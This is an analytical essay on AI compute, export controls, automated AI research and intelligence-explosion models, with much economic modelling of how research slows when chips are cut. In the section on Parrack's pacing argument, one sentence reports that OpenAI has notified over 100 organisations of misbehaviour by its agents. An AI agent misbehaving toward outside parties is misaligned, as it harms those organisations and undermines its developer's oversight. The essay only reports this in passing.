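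The remaining 77 to 90 per cent includes synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, as well as tests of ideas. Some of this is hard to separate from final runs, because synthetic data is used in them and an unreleased model may be a final run that disappointed. R&D compute also includes safety research, which used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

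These figures are also shares of spending, and chips do less arithmetic per dollar in experiments because they sit idle between runs and after crashes. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, final runs that took 10 per cent of spending would still account for only 18 per cent of FLOP.

No one has published final runs' share of the total for 2026, but at Anthropic it may have become even smaller. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. Much of the $10 billion paid for serving customers, and Anthropic's largest runs probably cost several times as much as a typical one. Still, the gap between total spending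 and the cost of final runs is large enough to be consistent with Kaplan's remark about how important compute remains for research.

Estimates of OpenAI's R&D compute weaken the critical-mass argument, which compared China's chip supply with the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing capacity of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to R&D. Matching that R&D compute would take about 870,000 H100s, whereas Harithas put the largest American training run at 100,000 GPUs. It would use nearly a fifth of the 4.6 million chips that Harithas expected China to have by then, or more, because many of those chips are weaker than an H100.

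However, a large share of spending doesn't prove that additional experiments are worth much. A company could use nine tenths of its R&D compute for experiments and learn almost nothing from the last tenth of them. Better evidence is that the company chose to run experiments on those chips when it could have used them for a larger final run or for paying customers. If it chose sensibly, the last chip used for experiments was worth about as much to the company as the last chip used for anything else. But a government that wants to slow a rival may care about different things than the company does, and AI companies may also be overspending.

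### Where a freed chip goes

The main reply to the plateau argument follows from this reasoning about the last chip. A company can use a chip-hour for final runs, experiments or serving customers. It moves chips between these uses until one more chip-hour is worth about the same in each, because otherwise it could gain by moving more. If a plateau makes large final runs less worthwhile, the company moves chips from them to experiments and serving customers. The value of an additional chip in those uses falls somewhat as the company adds more, because it has already run the most promising experiments. A chip's value therefore falls only as far as its value in the next best use.

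Suppose a company spends 10 per cent of its R&D compute on final runs and 90 per cent on experiments, and final runs become worthless. If all the freed chips go to experiments, experiment compute rises by a ninth. If research output grows with the logarithm of experiment compute, each doubling adds the same amount of output. The value of one more chip-hour is then inversely proportional to the compute already used for experiments, so it falls by 10 per cent. For a company like MiniMax, with 23 per cent in final runs, it falls by 23 per cent. The logarithm is an assumption, but any gently bending curve gives a similar answer, because final runs are a small part of the total.

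Under these assumptions, a government that denies a rival a chip hurts that rival nearly as much after the plateau as before. The premise that chips get their value from the largest training run would be wrong, and a flat loss curve would be weak evidence about the value of export controls.

A company can move chips from final runs to experiments because it already controls them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that developers may not be able to redirect the chips that cloud companies use to run their models, which made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, but those chips serve customers. The supply of good ideas may be a tighter limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute as one of several inputs to research, any of which can become a bottleneck if the others can't replace it. If researchers are the scarce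 input, the company would use the freed chips to test worse and worse ideas, and the chips' value would fall faster than in the example.

### When experiments lose value along with final runs

The reallocation argument assumes that experiments are as useful after the plateau as before. But many experiments are useful only because they improve the final run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a model that makes the connection explicit. In this model, an AI system's capability, measured by the length of the tasks it can complete, depends on effective compute (mC in the scaling law), and experiments raise m. The value of an experiment is therefore roughly

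(value of one more unit of effective compute) × C × (increase in m)

If more effective compute brings nothing, the first factor is zero, so the product is zero however much m increases. In the earlier example, two ideas with gains of 5 per cent each were worth 10^25 FLOP. A company that wouldn't notice the difference between a run of 10^26 FLOP and one of 1.1 × 10^26 wouldn't notice the gain from those ideas either. Moskovitz, like Douglas, says experiments reduce uncertainty before a big training run, and a company that no longer planned bigger runs would have less uncertainty to reduce.

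More efficient training would still save money. With the two ideas, the company could train the same model with about 9 per cent less compute, saving slightly more than it used to test all 20. But the savings can never exceed the cost of the final runs, and OpenAI would not have spent about $4.5 billion on experiments and related work in 2024 merely to save part of $500 million. More efficient inference could save more. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, so a method that gave the same answers with a fifth less inference compute would free a tenth of the company's total compute. That would save the company money, but it would improve its best model only if the company had a good use for the freed chips.

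The objection therefore succeeds against experiments on pretraining efficiency, but how much it matters overall depends on their share of the experiment budget, which no company has published. OpenAI's years of flat pretraining loss provide some indirect evidence. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If half of the 2025 figure was for R&D, R&D compute grew by more than 60 per cent while pretraining loss barely moved. Evidently OpenAI still thought it had good uses for the chips, and its reasoning models improved quickly meanwhile. But the company probably expected pretraining to resume, and part of the spending may have been preparation for the steep fall in loss that began in 2026. A company that believed the plateau was permanent might have bought fewer chips.

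### The argument under each kind of plateau

The objection holds only if extra effective compute is useless. Extra effective compute is still useful if runs have stopped growing only because companies lack chips, money or electricity. In that case, the loss curve still slopes downwards, and better methods are the only way left to move along it. On the illustrative curve, doubling m at a fixed 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss from 1.850 to 1.836, exactly as doubling the number of chips would. Experiments on pretraining efficiency therefore keep their full value, and may become more valuable because the company can no longer get the same improvement from a larger run.

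The same is true if companies agree to limit the size of training runs. But under a limit on loss, like the one Pachocki proposed, experiments on pretraining efficiency lose most of their value once a company has reached the agreed level, for as long as the limit lasts. A more efficient method then only reduces the compute needed to reach that level.

The argument is weakest when runs keep growing but add little capability. Making pretraining more efficient is then worth as little as adding more chips. *Small-Scale Experiments* claims that, for fixed pretraining data, a model's capabilities depend only on its pretraining loss. If so, changes to model design would not improve capabilities once the loss stopped falling. The benchmark results in *ArchSpace* suggest that models with nearly the same loss can still differ somewhat in capability, but the differences between its recipes were small.

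That leaves the search for other ways to improve a model. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since it produced large gains at OpenAI while pretraining loss was flat. It also uses many chips. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in just under four weeks, then used about 10,500 of them for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which took at least 1.7 times as much chip-time as pretraining. Beam was still improving when the run ended, with no sign of a plateau. Researchers also have to find out which tasks to train on, how to score the answers and how to keep such a run stable, and small trials may not settle those questions.

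The value of the search would depend on whether there is something to find. In early 2024 few people outside the leading companies expected reasoning models, and a company that had cut its experiments because pretraining gains seemed to be leveling off would have missed them. But one past success doesn't guarantee another. If gains from reinforcement learning also leveled off and nothing replaced it, experiments and final runs would both become less valuable, and chips would be worth mainly what they earn from serving customers.

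If data run out, experiments on data become more valuable, and experiments that only help a company train a bigger model on the same text become less so. The values that DeepMind's researchers originally fitted to the Chinchilla law give an idea of the difference. For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the limited size of the model contributes about 0.034 to the loss and the limited data about 0.084. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 0.007. A method that makes each token as useful as two lowers it by about 0.015, and the gap between the two widens as the model gets larger.

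Experiments on data may already be the more important kind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. For example, Reflection AI found that a standard set of filters would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the web text on science, code and mathematics that it kept for Beam. This text came to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 per cent of all the distinct text Beam trained on. Other experiments test how many times a model can usefully read the same text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* studied this with up to 64 passes.

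Synthetic data relies on chips most directly. A company needs inference to write and check the text, then training runs at several sizes to find out whether it helps. If this works, chips partly replace the missing data, and a country short of chips will also be short of training text. If it doesn't, better filtering and repetition can still stretch the existing supply of text by a limited amount, but further experiments on pretraining would eventually yield as little improvement as larger runs.

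## The case that automated research turns chips into researchers

A company with spare chips has needed people to decide what to run on them, and experienced AI researchers are scarce. Automation could remove that limit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. An AI system that could do all four would be software, so a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed, day and night. Its supply of chips would then limit how many researchers it had.

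This use of chips doesn't depend on larger pretraining runs. If models stopped improving, a company with twice as many chips could still run twice as many copies of the best model. But models have to become good enough to do research before the plateau. If they plateau before then, extra copies mostly produce more code for human researchers to check.

A company using automated researchers needs inference compute to run them and training compute to carry out the experiments they propose, as Somala points out in *Ban the H20*. Demand for inference compute is already growing quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

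### From chips to agents

The number of agents a cluster can run follows from three figures:

agents = (chips × tokens per chip per second × 86,400) / (tokens per agent per day)

DeepSeek has published figures that give a rough idea of the last two. Over 24 hours in February 2025, about 1,800 of its Nvidia H800 chips generated 168 billion tokens, or about 1,070 per chip per second. Its users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, and an agent running continuously at that speed would produce about 1.8 million tokens a day. If we round these figures to 1,000 tokens a second per chip and 2 million a day per agent, one chip supports 43 agents and a cluster of 100,000 chips supports 4.3 million. The real number would be lower, because research agents also need compute to read long files and records of earlier work.

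Agents that run on the strongest models need much more hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 to 2027. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model, the answer is about 1.9 billion. Working nonstop, they would put in as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. With top-tier models, the same hardware would supply the hours of only 140 million to 700 million employees. A top-tier agent therefore takes 11 to 57 times as much hardware. Applying that ratio to the cluster gives these numbers:

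| Chips running agents | Agents on an efficient model | Agents on a top-tier model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.3 million | 76,000 to 380,000 |
| 50,000 | 2.2 million | 38,000 to 190,000 |

Halving the cluster halves the number of agents. Even the lowest figure in the table is far more than the number of researchers at any AI company, and each agent works 168 hours a week. But the choice of model changes the count by more than a factor of ten, so the count means little unless we know how good the agents are.

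The table also leaves no chips for experiments. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips uses a fifth of them to run top-tier agents and the rest for experiments. It then has 15,000 to 76,000 agents, each with one to five chips for experiments. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The smallest test in the testing programme described earlier uses 10^20 FLOP and would take an agent with one H100 three days. The largest uses 10^23 FLOP and would take almost eight years with one chip, or more than a year and a half with five.

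Many agents would therefore have to share each large run, planning and analysing it together. The company might do better with fewer agents and more experiments. If it lost half its chips, it would do less research. It could keep the same number of agents, which would leave 30,000 chips for experiments instead of 80,000, or it could halve both the agents and the chips for experiments.

### Whether older chips are good enough

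Regulators set the thresholds in export controls mainly with training in mind, and Somala argues that this leaves a gap. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. According to Somala, chips typically use only about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity when they generate text, against 30 to 50 per cent in training. A chip one generation old might therefore deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the inference performance of a current one. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the US controls, outperforms the more powerful H100 by up to 20 per cent on some inference work because it has more and faster memory.

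Inference also works on small, scattered clusters, of which China has many. If Somala is right, a country with old or weak chips could run many automated researchers, though it would still struggle to run their larger experiments. Somala also calculates that a country with a fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the inference efficiency could run twice as much inference. But DeepSeek published the methods behind its efficiency, so American companies could use them too.

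More recent data suggest that new chips have a larger advantage in running agents than Somala thought. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in the world's capacity to run agents with the growth in its raw computing capacity, which was only 2.6-fold. New chips' ability to run agents has evidently improved more than their arithmetic speed. A country that can't buy them falls behind in agent capacity faster than a comparison of FLOP would show.

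### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a company's agents find a way to run an equally good model with half the compute. The same chips can then run twice as many agents to look for the next improvement. Better training methods can also make each agent more capable. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop could lead to a software intelligence explosion, meaning extremely fast AI progress that keeps speeding itself up through better algorithms and data, without any additional chips.

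The loop does not have to speed up, because later improvements are usually harder to find. In a simple model, this depends on a number r: how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If the amount of research per month grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Here are the times in months if the first doubling takes six:

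| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months, so something has to stop the process, such as a limit on software efficiency. Eth and Davidson think the evidence on how research effort has improved AI algorithms suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that such an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. The three and ten years refer to total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from more compute.

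Training a new model from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often takes experiments that use a lot of compute, so both are bottlenecks. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so they could become faster as the loop proceeds. Their argument holds as long as researchers can learn what they need from runs that use less compute.

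Some methods bring large gains only in large training runs, which makes that condition harder to meet. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such methods weaken the case for an explosion. Past efficiency gains came while training runs were growing, so some may not have been possible on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson expects the effect to be small, guessing that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

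### Why the starting stock matters

If software can improve this fast on existing hardware, export controls might seem less effective. They restrict new purchases but can't remove the chips a rival already has. A rival with enough chips to start the loop could make years of progress without buying any more.

But how fast the loop runs depends on how many chips a country has when it starts. Suppose that country A has twice as many chips as country B, that both start with the same software, and that r is 2. Assume also that twice as many chips do twice as much research. After 15 months, A's software is 16 times as efficient as at the start, while B's is only 2.6 times as efficient, because each doubling of efficiency takes B twice as long. A's chips can then do 12.5 times as much research as B's, since there are twice as many of them and each is about six times as productive. If B doubled its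 stock now, it would have as many chips as A but only a sixth of A's research capacity, whereas buying the same chips before the loop began would have made it A's equal.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a similar self-reinforcing cycle, in which the country with the most compute runs the experiments that lead to the next breakthroughs. The gap in the example would stay much smaller if B copied A's methods, or if r were below 1. It would also shrink if both countries approached the limits of what software can do. Their software would then be about equally good, and A's lead would return to two to one, entirely because of its chips.

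An estimate by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, also treats compute as the factor that sets the speed of that progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move compute from research that makes models more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustrative example, a company starts at 64 per cent. If they are right, even a severe cut would cause only a limited delay, which suggests that denying a rival chips could delay its intelligence explosion but might not prevent it.

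Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a political dispute over the same question. Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls think the United States has limited time to use its compute lead before AI systems can build their successors without human help. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others see that point as another step in the normal development of AI. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move towards self-reliance, whereas selling it chips would keep it dependent on the United States. Delaying a sale by a year costs the United States revenue and gains it about a year if Huang's side is right about the technology, but could decide which country leads if Anthropic's side is right.

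### Forethought's argument about the United States and China

The most direct application of this reasoning is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), which the research organisation Forethought published in October 2026. "Pacing" means deliberately running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks whether the United States could do it without losing to China. Parrack concludes that it could, arguing that America's lead in research is only a few months but its lead in compute is equivalent to several years.

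The first part of the argument is that pacing may not slow companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American companies time to protect themselves against spies. Parrack considers America's research lead largely illusory as long as China could erase it overnight by stealing a model's parameters, copying secret methods or training on an American model's outputs.

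The second part concerns research speed. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but both countries divide their chips among several companies, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to split into parallel tasks, Parrack estimates that its speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, which makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when both companies' models are equally capable.

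On these figures, the American company could match the Chinese company's research speed with 29 per cent of its own compute. If it used twice as much research compute as the Chinese company, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43 per cent of its compute left for safety and security.

The third part holds even if faster research brings the United States no lead at all. With equally good models, the country could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack suggests using several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and American companies together matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment:

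(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

If three American companies each matched China's entire research effort separately, the ratio would be 15.

This goes beyond Lennart Heim's earlier argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Heim compared the United States to a manufacturer with ten factories, which can spread its fixed costs and afford to try new products. He wrote that China could still train competitive models but could try fewer approaches and deploy less AI. Automated research makes that disadvantage more serious because a country's chips then limit how many researchers it has as well as how many experiments it can run.

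The argument also gives a government that is slowing its own AI companies a stronger reason to deny chips to a rival. The think tank IFP proposes giving companies incentives to move resources from automated research to uses such as inference and new applications if the research crosses certain risk thresholds. A country with far more chips than its rival gives up less by making this shift.

### Pooling, failed controls and a lost lead

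Parrack considers three ways the compute advantage could fail. The first is that China might pool its chips while the United States can't. For that reason, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* treats compute in a single project as decisive. It estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, about 10 per cent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China. The two sets of figures cover somewhat different periods, but they suggest that a single project with all of China's chips would have at least as much compute as OpenAI and about two thirds as much as Google. By the square-root rule, such a project would do research about 80 per cent as fast as Google could with all its compute.

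Pooling could therefore eliminate most of the American advantage in research speed. Harithas made a similar point about training runs. But a chip in the national project can't also run AI workers in factories, offices or the army, and this drawback matters more once chips can do the work of people. Pooling also doesn't reduce the nine-to-one ratio in total compute.

Export controls might also fail while the United States is slowing down. In one Rhodium Group scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The American compute advantage over China then peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes. In another scenario, with strict enforcement and no H200 sales, the advantage rises to 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly,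 but only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly.

These ratios count the chips that Chinese companies rent as well as those they own, so they are not directly comparable with Parrack's. But if Parrack's nine-to-one ratio fell to three to one, and the gap between leading companies shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, the American company's research would be only about 8 per cent faster than its Chinese rival's. The United States could still run three times as many AI workers, but it could not slow its research much without falling behind.

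The third danger is that the United States accidentally lets China pull ahead. Chips offer some protection if China steals an American model, because it still needs hardware to run the copies. They offer less if China secretly develops a clearly better model itself. Having nine times as many agents may not make up for the American agents being weaker, and in an accelerating loop the better agents would widen their lead. Parrack's conclusion is therefore most likely to hold if the United States slows down only slightly and can tell how far China has got.

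### What more copies cannot supply

Sceptics doubt that a million agents would do nearly as much research as a million researchers. Agents that work in parallel often pursue the same idea or wait for one another's results. Under the square-root rule implied by Parrack's figures, nine times as much compute gives only three times the research speed. Duplication also weakens the feedback loop. If doubling the number of agents raised research output only 1.4-fold, and better methods added agents without making them more capable, progress in the table's row with r at 2 would be steady, with a doubling every six months, instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden list diminishing returns to parallel work among their model's assumptions, so their estimates already allow for them, but the size of the effect for AI agents is uncertain.

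Waiting also limits progress. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 25 are a training run that nobody can shorten. If agents do everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 32.5 days. Even if they do everything else instantly, the project takes 25 days. Some information also comes only from outside the company, such as how customers use a new product over several months, and adding agents doesn't shorten that wait.

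A thousand copies of one model also share its weaknesses in judgement, so they may all choose the same unpromising experiment. Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks test software engineering more than the ability to choose research ideas. They also cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. That is some evidence of research judgement, but choosing between two given ideas is easier than thinking of a good one.

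People may also remain a bottleneck because companies want them to check the work. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers can produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, and that AI systems may make more mistakes than humans. If a company insisted on human review of every important decision, adding agents would eventually only lengthen the review queue. If it let other agents review the work, it would again need more chips, and it would have to trust those agents.

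These limits have different consequences for export controls. If human judgement or time with customers limits research, extra chips add little, so a rival with fewer chips loses little. If the wait for experiments to finish limits research, a software intelligence explosion becomes less likely but chips become more valuable, because a company with more of them can run more experiments at once and finish many of the large ones sooner.

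## How much research slows when compute is cut

A company that loses chips can run fewer experiments and fewer research agents. Even people who accept that research needs compute disagree about how much this would slow the company's research. Export controls would stay powerful even after a pretraining plateau if a company with a fifth of the chips did research a fifth as fast, but they would achieve much less if its researchers could make up most of the loss by choosing experiments more carefully.

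### Researchers and experiments as inputs

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common choice for AI research is

R = [aL^p + (1 − a)E^p]^(1/p), where p = (s − 1)/s

R is the research a company does in a month, L is its researchers' work and E is its experiment compute. (L and E meant other things in the scaling laws above.) The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers' work counts relative to compute. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because s stays the same however much of each input the company has.

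A lab can substitute researchers' effort for compute, or compute for researchers. Researchers who are short of compute can think longer about which experiments to run, use smaller models and learn more from each result. A lab short of researchers can automatically launch hundreds of variants of an experiment and keep whichever works best. These substitutions work well if s is high but hardly at all if s is close to zero, in which case the scarcer input limits how fast research goes.

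Suppose that a is 0.5 and that a company starts with L = E = 1, which makes R = 1. It keeps all its researchers but loses four fifths of its experiment compute, so E falls to 0.2. If s is 0.5, then p is −1 and

R = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/0.2) = 1/3

Research is then three times slower. Other values of s give these results:

| s | How the inputs combine | Slowdown from a fivefold cut in E |
|---|---|---|
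| Close to 0 | Only in fixed proportions | 5 times |
| 0.5 | Each replaces the other poorly | 3 times |
| 1 | Each keeps a constant share of spending | 2.2 times |
| 2 | Each replaces the other well | 1.9 times |
| Without limit | Interchangeable | 1.7 times |

When s = 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × E^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. If a is 0.5, research grows with the square root of experiment compute.

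In every row, losing the first 1 per cent of experiment compute reduces research by about 0.5 per cent, so the compute elasticity of research starts at 0.5 whatever s is. The rows differ because this elasticity changes as the cut gets deeper. Once the company has lost four fifths of its experiment compute, the elasticity has risen to 0.83 if s is 0.5 and fallen to 0.31 if s is 2. We therefore can't use evidence about small changes in compute to predict the effect of a severe shortage, which is what export controls are meant to cause.

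### Which input is scarce

The table assumes that the company starts with a balance of researchers and compute. That matters a great deal. Here is the same fivefold cut for a company that starts with ten times as much experiment compute (L = 1, E = 10), and for one that starts with ten times as much researchers' work (L = 10, E = 1):

| s | Slowdown if compute was plentiful | Slowdown if researchers' work was plentiful |
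|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 1.3 times |
| Without limit | 3.7 times | 1.1 times |

A low s, meaning that researchers can't easily replace experiments, makes chips valuable only where compute is scarcer than researchers. A company short of researchers can lose most of its chips without much harm, because it didn't have enough people to use them. Supporters of export controls often argue that s is low, but this helps their case only if compute is also the scarcer input.

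Automation makes researchers' work more plentiful, so it moves companies towards the last column, where s matters most. If s is 0.5, a company with plenty of automated researchers would do research 4.6 times more slowly after the cut, compared with 1.3 times if s is 2. These figures assume that the company can keep all its automated researchers running, which also takes chips.

### When the researchers run on chips too

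If agents do all the research, a shortage of chips reduces L as well as E. Suppose a company has a fifth of its former chips and divides them between agents and experiments in the same proportion as before. Both inputs fall to a fifth, and the factor can come out of the brackets:

[a(L/5)^p + (1 − a)(E/5)^p]^(1/p) = R/5

Research is now five times slower whatever the value of s, because the formula has constant returns to scale, so cutting both inputs to a fifth cuts output to a fifth. Agents may substitute very well for experiments, but they also need chips, so the company can't escape the shortage by switching from one to the other.

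In practice the loss is probably smaller, because agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A company that loses four fifths of its agents loses less than four fifths of what they contributed, and the remaining agents are as fast and capable as before. Suppose that agents' work grows with the square root of their number and that s is 1. The cut then reduces L by a factor of 2.2 and E by a factor of 5, making research about 3.3 times slower (√2.2 × √5). With human researchers, the same cut in experiments would make research 2.2 times slower. On these assumptions, the slowdown factor is about 50 per cent larger under full automation.

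The extra slowdown for automated research depends on how much parallel experiments also overlap. If total research output grew only with the square root of the company's total compute, a fivefold cut would slow automated research by a factor of 2.2, no more than it slows human research in the example.

Companies are likely to spend some time between these two cases, with agents doing part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this stage. In its model, research consists of many tasks. Agents can do some of them, and only humans can do the rest. The parameter s measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli's baseline for s is 0.61, so a backlog in the human tasks delays all the research.

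Suppose agents supply ten times as much work as a company's human researchers, and the company then loses four fifths of the compute that runs the agents. By Tadepalli's formula, research slows by a factor of 1.6 if agents can do half of the tasks and by a factor of 3.7 if they can do 90 per cent. The slowdown is small at half because the company already had more agents than it could use well. Even an unlimited number would have raised its research output to only about six times what the humans could produce alone. At 90 per cent, that ceiling is more than 360 times the humans' output, and the supply of agents limits research.

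Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs agents and leaves out experiment compute, so a real chip shortage would probably slow research more than in these results. The value of 0.61 is also an assumption, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 plausible. Similar models have based their values on how well capital replaces labour in the whole economy, which is only loosely related to what happens in an AI lab.

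### Estimates from AI companies

The first attempt to measure s at AI companies is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They couldn't observe research output directly, so they looked at how companies reacted to prices. Between 2014 and 2024 a given amount of computation became far cheaper relative to a researcher's salary. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES function implies

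ln(E/L) = constant + s × ln(w/r)

where w is a researcher's wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of this line is s. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company with an s of 1 will double its compute per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu estimated s at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. At that value, the company with cheaper compute would use six times as much per researcher. If a is 0.5 and the inputs are balanced, a fivefold cut in experiment compute would slow its research by a factor of about 1.8.

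They then tried a different definition of E. Researchers may need experiments close to the size of their company's largest models, so E became the number of such experiments the company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used to train those models. Although arithmetic became cheaper, the largest training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute, which suggests that researchers had no good substitute for these experiments. The new estimate of s was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, a fivefold cut in the number of near-frontier experiments makes research five times slower.

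The same data therefore support nearly opposite conclusions. If raw compute is the relevant input, the history of AI research gives some reason to prefer the higher estimate. Research compute grew much faster than staff for a decade, and companies kept buying more. They would have had less reason to do so if s and a were both 0.5, because even unlimited compute would then let a fixed staff do only twice as much research as it did with balanced inputs. But if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, the number of useful experiments per researcher grew far less than compute did, so an s near zero also fits this history. The choice between the estimates depends largely on whether experiments must be near full scale.

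Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though a different but constant ratio wouldn't affect them. The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because that estimate is supposed to show how companies adjusted the number of near-frontier experiments, and the assumption holds that number constant.

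The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method assumes that a company could buy as much compute as it wanted at the going price, which is doubtful for years when chips were scarce.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions:

| Version | s with raw compute | s with near-frontier experiments |
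|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted with local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the last row, Whitfill and Wu account for a possible common cause of changes in pay and compute use. For example, researchers might have become more productive, which could have raised their pay while they also learned to use more compute. Whitfill and Wu used only the differences in pay that came from skilled workers' wages in each company's area, and the results changed little.

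The near-frontier estimates stay close to zero or below it in every version. Whitfill and Wu consider the raw-compute results similar across versions too, but s falls to 0.89 with different compute prices. At that value, just below 1, compute and researchers would be weak complements, meaning that a shortage of one makes the other less useful. If the two start in balance, the slowdown from a fivefold compute cut rises modestly, from 1.8 times to about 2.3 times. The difference would matter more for a company with plenty of automated researchers.

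Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. A company could give extra compute to randomly chosen research teams and compare their progress with that of other teams, so the effect of compute would not have to be inferred from prices. It could also publish how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and inference, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* requests. These shares would show whether companies ran no more near-frontier experiments as they grew.

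### An older measurement from computer vision

In an earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson studied published research on image recognition from 2012 to 2021. Unlike Whitfill and Wu, they could measure output directly, because papers in this field reported results on the same two tests. ImageNet tests whether a program can say what a picture shows, and COCO tests whether it can find objects within a picture.

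The researchers measured each paper's contribution as its new model's improvement over the earlier models usually used for comparison. The inputs were the compute used to train the new model and the ability of the paper's authors. To estimate ability, the researchers trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal standing from the authors' records.

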